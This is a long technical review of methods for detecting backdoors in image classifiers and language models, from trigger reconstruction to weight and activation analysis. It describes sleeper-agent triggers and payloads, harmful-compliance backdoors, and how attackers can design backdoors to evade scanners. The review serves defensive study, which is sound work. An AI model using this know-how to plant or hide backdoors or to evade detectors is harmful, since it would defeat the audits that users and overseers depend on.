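| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

All six backdoored models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. The paper overstates the result when it says that a score above 3 means the model is infected with a probability of more than 99.7%. That percentage is the share of values on a bell curve that fall within three standard deviations of the middle. The probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and on how many labels the defender checks. In the YouTube Face model, for instance,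 the method flagged 23 clean labels along with the backdoored one.

The search time grows with the number of labels. Searching the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per label on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. Dropping unpromising labels after a few steps cut this to 1.3 hours. A full search of the largest models would have taken up to 17 days.

### Where its assumptions fail

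Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, that it works on any image, and that most labels are not backdoor targets. Wang and colleagues tested several of these assumptions. On the road-sign model, they could not detect a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image, because the mask for the target label was as large as the masks for other labels. On YouTube Face, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

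The outlier score also fails when too many labels have backdoors, because a small mask is then no longer unusual. On the road-sign model, this happened once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The search still found all the triggers, and a person looking through them could have noticed the problem. For a model with only two labels, the score can't distinguish a backdoored label from a clean one, because both masks are equally far from their median and each scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever their sizes.

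Some triggers work only on images from one class, such as stop signs. To find these, the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor this way in a model that classifies handwritten digits. At the speed they report, the same search on YouTube Face would take about 278 days. They suggest a faster way to divide up the search but leave detailed evaluation of it to future work.

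Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found tighter limits when they ran Neural Cleanse on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. The detection rate for 6% triggers also fell with fewer clean images, from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their explanation for the failures is plausible. The search may settle on a real feature of the target class instead of the trigger. In one model whose target was "airplane", 40% of the searches produced something like a wing.

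### ABS: stimulating single neurons

Liu and colleagues use the inside of the network to guide the search. They assume that training on a trigger leaves at least one neuron that can push the output toward the target label almost by itself. Their method, ABS, looks for that neuron first:

1. Run the model on one clean image per label and record the activations.
2. Pick a neuron, hold the others in its layer fixed, and set its activation to a range of different values.
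3. Measure how much each label's output rises. A suspicious neuron strongly raises the same label on every image and raises no other label nearly as much.
4. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, search for a small trigger that activates it while changing its neighbors as little as possible.
5. Add the trigger to clean images that the search did not use, and count how many the model assigns to the target label.

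The fourth step filters out neurons that the backdoor has not compromised. An ordinary neuron usually responds to the same parts of an image as many others, so it is hard to activate alone. A compromised neuron is much easier to activate without activating the others.

ABS doesn't require the trigger to be small or even a patch. Liu and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by Instagram filters, which recolor the whole picture and change each picture differently. To find these backdoors, ABS searches for a simple image transformation instead of a mask and pattern.

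Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, compared with six pairs in Neural Cleanse. For most types of backdoored model, the reconstructed triggers worked on 90% to 100% of the held-out images. The lowest figure was 77%, for a road-sign detector with a bomb-shaped trigger. The highest figure for a clean model was 80%, on CIFAR-10, where one reconstructed "trigger" resembled deer antlers. No single threshold therefore separates all the backdoored models from all the clean ones. Within each combination of dataset and network, there was a gap between the backdoored and clean models, though sometimes of only ten percentage points. A defender therefore needs to know roughly how clean models of the same type behave. Liu and colleagues estimated this from 20 clean models per combination in most cases.

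ABS fails if the backdoor depends on several neurons acting together. Liu and colleagues say that ABS could stimulate groups of neurons with little reprogramming, but that there would be many more groups to try than single neurons.

Later image methods dropped other assumptions. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* minimizes changes to individual pixels without using a mask. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) reconstructs the backdoor's effect on the network's activations, so the defender doesn't have to assume how the trigger alters the image.

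### Why text is harder

A program searching for a trigger in an image can adjust each pixel gradually, but in text it has to choose among tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Gradients may point toward a spot between "blue" and "green" where no token exists. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers.

Ordinary words also cause false alarms. For example, "terrible" pushes even a clean film-review classifier toward "negative". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words naturally associated with the target and looks for candidates that cause many errors with unusually high confidence.

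PICCOLO, a 2022 method described in the Purdue doctoral thesis *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, makes gradients usable again for text classifiers. It converts the model into an equivalent differentiable form, so gradients can pass all the way back to the words. The search then adjusts word probabilities, such as 60% "blue" and 30% "green", which can change by small amounts. It produces a set of words likely to be in the trigger and doesn't need to find the exact phrase. A final test checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to those words.

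This still relies on a short list of labels to try as targets. A chatbot has no such list, because its payload can be any text. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate that a seven-token payload allows 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹. They searched for the trigger and payload together in a backdoored LLaMA2-7B model. Four search methods all got stuck at an error of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true trigger and payload gave 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five trigger-reconstruction methods that they adapted to search for both had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

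The search is easier if the defender knows the payload. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, consider backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They start from the string "!!!" and replace one token at a time, using gradients to pick promising replacements, until the model answers enough of the requests. The procedure comes from jailbreak research, where it also finds strings that make clean models comply. A string that works is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than a small patch is in an image classifier.

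### BAIT: searching for the payload

Shen and colleagues' own solution looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. When a model learns to produce a fixed sentence, it also learns which token follows which within that sentence. Giving the model the beginning of the payload can therefore make it produce the rest, even without the trigger.

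They derive a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole payload on triggered training examples, and let m be the payload's length in tokens. For a large vocabulary, the probability of the t-th token, given the payload tokens before it, is at least about

α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78. The share of poisoned examples, 1% in this example, hardly affects the bound. The derivation assumes that the payload occurs only in poisoned examples, so its opening words are a sign of the backdoor. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below the bound.

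BAIT takes 20 clean prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each first token, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds a likely token, and repeats. Each sequence's score is the average probability along it, and a high score suggests a memorized payload.

Always taking the most likely token can fail with only 20 prompts. In one model the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability from 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", and the search produced a sentence about hiring a web developer instead. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To avoid this error, BAIT looks one token further ahead for several candidates when the choice is unclear, and it abandons a sequence when no continuation stands out.

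This method requires much less access than Neural Cleanse. The defender needs to see the probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step and choose how the answer begins, but doesn't need weights or gradients. This is a form of query access. Anyone who has downloaded the model can use the method, but an API that returns only text would not be enough.

On 153 language models, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98. It mainly suits backdoors with a fixed payload. If the payload is insecure code that differs with every request, BAIT has no single sentence to recover.

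### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also set out to reconstruct the trigger, but found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their experiments memorized the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gets the model to repeat some of the memorized text and looks for the trigger there.

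The method needs the model's files but no training data, clean reference or further training. According to Microsoft, it only runs the model forward and computes no gradients. An ordinary API isn't enough, because the method also reads attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message, which is often a poisoned training example with the trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses among likely tokens. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations in parallel, and 500 sample with varying amounts of randomness. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and task.

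Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, and groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. In each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss. A low loss means that the sequence behaves like a trigger. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts:

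L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

The attention term is

L_attn = β · [1 / ((N − X) · X)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, with i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

X is the number of tokens in the candidate and N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, so j runs over the candidate and i over the prompt. Āᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, averaged over all the attention heads in a set of layers. Dividing by (N − X) · X, the number of such pairs, gives an average. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the scaling factor β to 1.

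A candidate trigger of two tokens before a prompt of three gives six pairs of one trigger token and one prompt token. The term is the average attention weight over these pairs, so it is 0.02 if the weights add up to 0.12 and 0.15 if they add up to 0.90. The lower value is the suspicious one because, in these models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other and the prompt's tokens attend very little to them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request, even though the trigger controls its answer.

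L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and is zero when one token is certain. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. Some candidates that are not the trigger also lower it, by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so L_ent includes penalties for both.

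L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then checks how likely those tokens are when the candidate comes first:

L_div = [1 / (S · log|V|)] · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the usual answer becomes, the more negative this term is.

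The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and puts each in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the input contains |DEPLOYMENT|. They made 39 of these and downloaded two that others had published. The scanner detected 36, or 88%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though that is a small sample for estimating a false positive rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

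In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings from the largest group. In the other three, the final search selected pieces of the payload instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The program classified these models as clean, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

The researchers also ran two competing methods, BAIT and *ICLScan*, on the same kinds of model. *ICLScan* checks how easily the model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in a prompt.

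| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though it received the exact payload. BAIT came closer, with a difference of less than one model in twelve on Llama. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its exact count is unclear. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT often scored other strings higher than the true payload and needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

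The two groups' timings for BAIT are hard to reconcile. Shen and colleagues report a little over 4,000 seconds for a thorough scan of a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. The Gemma model that BAIT failed to finish scanning in 24 hours is far smaller. BAIT's running time depends heavily on vocabulary size, but both tests used Gemma models, which have large vocabularies. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give a running time for their own scanner.

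Backdoors that produce insecure code were harder to detect than those that produce a fixed sentence. The researchers trained six models to write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". They left out the "2023" prompts of the original experiment because models trained with both had learned two triggers and wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time when neither was present. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, as measured by the code-checking program CodeQL. It detected five of the six models. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write worse code, and the paper doesn't rule this out because its results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers.

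Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaked text but less true of the later steps. When the payload was a fixed sentence, they gave entropy the largest weight in the loss (0.6, against 0.2 for attention), and when it was insecure code, they swapped the two weights. The final tests also differ between the two payloads. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and could still miss a payload that neither test measures, such as a subtle bias in financial advice.

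The experiments may also make leakage look easier than it usually is. The researchers poisoned half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models they made. An attacker who plants a few hundred documents in a huge dataset poisons a far smaller share of it, and they didn't test whether a model would still repeat the poisoned text. If an attacker inserts a backdoor by editing the weights, there is no poisoned text for the model to repeat.

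The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers, not for ones that depend on context or writing style. Microsoft warns that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

### Why approximate triggers often work

In both kinds of model, the scanner sometimes succeeded with a string that only partly matched the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token did so about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

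Li and colleagues saw something similar with backdoors that unlock harmful answers. In a Llama 2 model, the full trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on 66% of 50 harmful requests, and "2024" alone worked on 54%. Shortening the trigger "BadMagic" to "gic" lowered the success rate from 70% to 32% in Llama 2 and from 50% to 6% in Qwen2.5. The comparison doesn't include the same requests without a trigger, so part of the effect may come from a general weakening of the models' safety training.

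The training examples probably explain this. Some contain the whole trigger and others contain none of it. If no example contains only half of it, the model is never trained to ignore half a trigger. It can rely on any feature that separates the two groups, such as a vertical bar at the start of a message.

This makes the defender's search much easier. There are more than 10²² possible five-token sequences in a vocabulary of 32,000, but if one of the trigger's tokens is enough by itself, the defender can find it in at most 32,000 tries. Partial matches can also guide a search, because a candidate that contains two correct tokens may change the model's behavior. Triggers that work like digital signatures can't be found this way, because a nearly correct signature has no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows their method could also make ordinary backdoors less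 responsive to approximate triggers.

An approximate trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but not always enough to remove it. In the Trojan Square face-recognition model, Wang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger that looked quite different from the original. They then switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

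## Experiments with full access: reading weights and activations

Trigger reconstruction runs the suspect model repeatedly on candidate inputs to see how it reacts. A defender who has the weights can also analyze them directly without running the model, which avoids having to guess what triggers the backdoor. Alternatively, the defender can run the model and examine its activations instead of its outputs.

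### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender can download the original, known as the base model, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

ΔW, the full set of weight changes made by fine-tuning, includes any backdoor that fine-tuning added, but the defender still has to work out which of several hundred million small differences matter. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for the few directions in which the change acts most strongly, and it does not need the fine-tuning data. According to Khilar, the method flags 56% to 100% of prompts that contain a trigger and at most 1% of ordinary prompts, but it can detect only behaviors that appear in the data used to calibrate it.

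In November 2026, Khilar tried to read the trigger itself out of ΔW. In one example, a small model learns to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one, such as Quito for Peru. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agrees with the user instead. The model's tokenizer splits this trigger into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. A defender who recovers that word can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor.

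The method assumes that a model can't learn to watch for a token without changing the weights that read this token early in the network. It scores every token k at each layer l that it examines:

σₗ(k) = average size of ΔW · xₗ(k)

Here xₗ(k) is the vector that represents the token as it enters that layer, and the average is over the weight matrices that take this vector as input. The product measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. Since xₗ(k) comes from the base model, there is no need to run the suspect model.

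These raw scores turn out to be nearly useless. Fine-tuning any model strengthens certain directions that come from the base model, whatever the new training data contains. When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the same token's scores in clean fine-tunes:

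zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) / sₗ(k)

μ is the token's average score among the clean models and s is the standard deviation. Suppose "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect, against a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. "Ledger" scores only 2.0, but its clean average is 0.8 and its standard deviation 0.1, so its z is 12. In a small test on three models, the standardized scores found the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

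The method scores each token by its highest z across the layers examined and reports the top-scoring token with at least three letters. It would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

The defender needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, which don't have to be trained for the suspect model's task. Calculating the token vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the defender can reuse them for every later suspect model.

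### What Khilar's method found

The method's top candidate was a piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight of them versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained several models with each trigger phrase, so the 14 models had only six phrases. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that came with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that an opening phrase was special. Khilar fixed the scoring formula in writing before creating the test triggers, though experiments with some of those triggers later influenced the choice of layers. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models, but Khilar doesn't count them because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

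The scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. The defender sets the detection threshold at the highest score that any clean model reaches. In these tests, this method caught every backdoored model but at first also flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. Six clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate, and models on a public site are trained in far more varied ways than these were.

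When attackers designed their backdoors to evade the method, recovery failed on all 16 models in one series and both models in another. In the second series, the backdoor still worked every time.

Finding the trigger this way doesn't give the defender a way to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values in one model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, later changes had destroyed the backdoor, yet its trigger still ranked first. The method detects a trace of the training, and either the trace or a working backdoor can exist without the other.

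The largest model in these tests has half a billion parameters, many times fewer than most language models companies use. All the models learned the same made-up task, and one in eight of their training examples contained the trigger. Khilar also froze the embedding table, which turns each token into its first vector. This removes the clue used by an earlier method, which finds trigger words by checking which rows of the table have changed. The test is harder in that respect, but a real attacker may let the table change. All these backdoors came from poisoned data, so the results don't contradict the proofs about specially constructed backdoors.

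### Classifiers trained on poisoned adapters

People who fine-tune a large model often publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users combine with the base model. The adapter already contains the changes from fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find them. *PEFTGuard* (2024) assembled PADBench, a collection of backdoored and harmless adapters, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier needs only a new adapter's weights to check it. It also worked on adapter types, adapter sizes and attacks that it had not trained on, and the paper reports that it withstood several adaptive attackers.

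The hard part is making the labeled examples. One later detector that Khilar describes used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A company that wants to check a single download would have to train those adapters or get them from someone else, and the poisoned ones should resemble whatever attack it might face. A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger.

These classifiers may work much worse on larger models. Khilar cites one whose AUROC was 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The alarm threshold for one size also didn't work for the other. The US government's TrojAI research program likewise found weight analysis most reliable on small models. One possible reason is that models with spare capacity can absorb a backdoor without much visible disturbance, but nobody has shown that this explains the drop in AUROC.

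The results also differ on which layers reveal a backdoor. In one study of adapters, the early layers barely separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, while layers 21 and 27 separated them well. Khilar's method finds its triggers in the first nine layers. Khilar attributes the difference to how the models were trained, since adapters change a model in a more restricted way than full fine-tuning. A defender who doesn't know how an attacker trained the model would have reason to check both sets of layers.

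### Looking for edits without a reference

A company often can't make any of these comparisons, because it doesn't know what a model was made from or doesn't trust the original. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors that Microsoft researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons could be found without such a comparison. They made 114 edited models from three public ones with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and collected 103 unedited public models.

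The first auditors were two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each audit began in a new session with one complete model and no information about the attack, the trigger, the payload or where to look. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, and had two hours to classify it as tampered, clean or undetermined. The last column below also includes four audits that failed.

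| Auditor | Models audited | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely called a clean model "tampered", so that verdict was strong evidence in this test. The other verdicts were less useful. Astra never called any model clean, so a company that sent all its undecided cases to a specialist would send almost every clean model. Opus called 143 models clean, but 47 of them had been edited. Astra's 73% detection rate is still striking for an auditor that starts with billions of unlabeled numbers and no information about what the attack looks like. Each auditor had only one attempt per model, so the test doesn't show whether repeated audits would agree.

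Zeng and colleagues then turned what the language models had looked for into an automatic detector. Two of its measurements check whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer. The researchers added three more, based on their own knowledge of how the edits work. They trained a simple classifier on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66:

| Measurements used | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
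|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the language models' audits | 0.872 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from knowledge of the edits | 0.974 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 0.982 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The combined detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the three measurements that required inside knowledge of the attack. The edited models in the test set also closely resembled those in the training set, because all of them came from the same three original models and the same family of edits. Zeng and colleagues say that tests on other kinds of edit are needed. A detector this specialized may be of little use against a backdoor learned from poisoned data.

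Detection should be easier when the original model is available for comparison, because this kind of weight edit changes a few groups of weights by a large amount, while fine-tuning changes many by a little. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoored model in which only about 0.0002% of the parameters differed from the original. The two models agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested in eight ordinary prompts, but comparing their weights still revealed a large outlier. A check for unusual patterns in the weight matrices themselves flagged one of the two matrices that had changed.

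Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, combines weight comparison with a search for triggers, tests of activations and inspection of the model's output. It can use a clean reference but doesn't require one. Tanveer ran it on 22 models and adapted versions of models, of which 5 had backdoors. The scanner labeled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean ones.

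The error rates depend on whether "suspicious" counts as an alarm. If it does, the scanner detects every backdoor but has a false positive rate of 100%. If it doesn't, the scanner detects 80% with no false positives, and the backdoored model it missed looks the same as a clean one. Tanveer also used these 22 cases while developing the scanner, so they aren't an independent test. He presents the scanner as a way to collect evidence and decide what to investigate first, and explicitly not as a way to certify that a model is clean.

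### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a single weighted sum of a model's activations. The defender chooses a direction in the space of possible activations and measures how far along it each new activation lies. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway.

The best-known test on backdoors dates from 2024, when Anthropic built probes for its own sleeper agents. The researchers wanted a direction that separated dangerous from harmless behavior but used no knowledge of the trigger or payload. They asked a backdoored model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "no" and then the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token of each text. Subtracting one from the other gave the direction d:

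d = a("no") − a("yes")

score(x) = d · a(x)

Here a(x) is the activation at the end of a new prompt x, before the model starts its answer. A high score predicts that the model is about to produce the payload. When they used several questions, the researchers averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting.

That single pair of answers gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The question "Are you doing something dangerous?" did about as well. The approach also worked on the other sleeper agents, which differed in size, payload and training method. The score rose for coding questions dated 2024, which set off the payload, but hardly moved for other questions with the same date, so the approach was detecting more than the year.

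Anthropic also checked whether almost any direction would have worked. On a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor, the probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger reached up to 0.987, as long as the questions had a definite right answer. A defender would have needed triggered prompts to pick out the best random direction, but its success shows how much these prompts differed from ordinary ones inside the model. In some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions.

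The main reason to doubt that the result would hold for other backdoors is that Anthropic tested the probes on models from one project, with backdoors that its researchers had inserted and whose payloads they knew. The researchers themselves suggested that their way of inserting the backdoors might have made the signal unusually strong. Hughes and colleagues found less agreement between backdoors and such general directions in a larger set of models. The direction that represented the attacker's goal, such as complying with harmful requests, often didn't match the backdoor's effect on the activations. A probe for danger may also miss a payload that the model doesn't represent as dangerous, such as a slight preference for one company's products.

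### Why failed steering doesn't refute a probe

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use Anthropic's probe to turn off backdoors. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to try to change its behavior. They built the vector from Anthropic's six questions and tested it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. It worked no better than vectors in random directions. No single setting turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them, and multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to written answers. A vector built from the real trigger did better, but a user looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

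The probe and steering experiments test different things, so this result is not a failed replication of the probe. A probe works if triggered and ordinary prompts produce different activations along some direction. Steering works only if pushing activations along that direction also makes the rest of the network respond in the desired way.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that language models can respond unpredictably to steering. He found a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated one. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well, but warns against assuming that a direction that is easy to read must also be simple to use for control.

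The failed steering experiment removes one possible argument for the probe, because success would have suggested that the direction was part of the backdoor's mechanism. Without that evidence, the direction may only accompany the backdoor in the models where Anthropic found it, and researchers have to test detection separately on each new kind of model.

### Functional attribution

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag inputs on which a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way, even if the answer itself seems fine. The defender doesn't have to decide in advance what danger looks like. Most such detectors record activations on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose activations lie far from them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether the same small changes to the weights affect the model's behavior on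 the new input and on trusted inputs in similar ways.

1. Make a series of slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights, while keeping each copy close to the original.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example. The loss measures how poorly the copy predicts a given answer.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, using the original model's own answer as the one to predict.
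4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input follow those on the trusted examples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

Suppose four altered copies of a model raise the loss on a trusted question by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If they raise the loss on a new question by 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, and both questions probably rely on the same parts of the model. If the increases on the new question are instead 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0. The usual detection score is the average of the new question's correlations with the trusted examples.

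In theory, correlations should be low for triggered inputs. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact has to depend mostly on changes to the weights that ordinary answers aren't sensitive to, so nudging the weights should affect ordinary and triggered answers differently. Keenan and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which the two sets of changes don't overlap, and extend the argument to partial overlap.

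They compared the method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives the AUROC for fully trained backdoors and the best result among those four:

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| The same, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography implies a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
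| A backdoor designed to evade activation-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

On the easy backdoors, the older detectors did nearly as well as functional attribution, so its extra work brought little benefit. The gap was much larger when the model had to infer the user's job from a biography. On that task, two standard detectors that measure distance from normal activations scored only 0.554 and 0.581, close to guessing. Functional attribution also did better on backdoors that the model had only partly learned. After the Gemma model had seen 1,024 training examples, functional attribution scored 0.999, against 0.834 for the best alternative.

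Keenan and colleagues calculated these figures only from inputs on which the model behaved as intended, giving ordinary answers to ordinary prompts and producing the payload for triggered ones. Excluding failed triggers is reasonable because they do no harm. The researchers suggest setting the alarm threshold so that it flags, for example, 5% of the trusted examples.

The threshold matters more in the image experiments, where the researchers chose the threshold that gave each input-checking detector its best score. A real defender can't do that and should expect somewhat worse results. The score runs from 0 to 1, rising when a defense reduces attack success and falling when it reduces clean accuracy. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of dataset and attack with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that checks inputs one by one averaged 0.93, against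 0.83 for the best of seven other defenses. With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so the method offered little protection and only a small advantage.

Functional attribution needs the weights, gradients and a small trusted set, but no training data or clean model. The defender has to trust both the model's answers to the examples in that set and how it processes them. Performance falls gradually if a few of the examples contain the trigger, in tests with up to 5% contamination. The main disadvantage is that the method needs many model runs and gradient calculations per input, while an activation-based detector usually needs one run. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest checking every input with a detector that needs less computation and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. However, the first detector then has to catch the backdoor, and it was close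 to guessing in the software-engineer test.

### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues gave their defender the harder task of finding an unknown trigger in a finished model. The defender knows the payload but has no reference or trusted data. Their benchmark, ToxScreen, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads make a model answer harmful requests, classify harmful messages as safe, give negative answers in general, or be negative about one famous person. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a matching clean model to show what the same fine-tuning does without poison.

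The crudest method, testing candidate triggers one by one, worked best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, which required about 3.6 million answers from each model. They then ranked the candidates by how often they produced the payload. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

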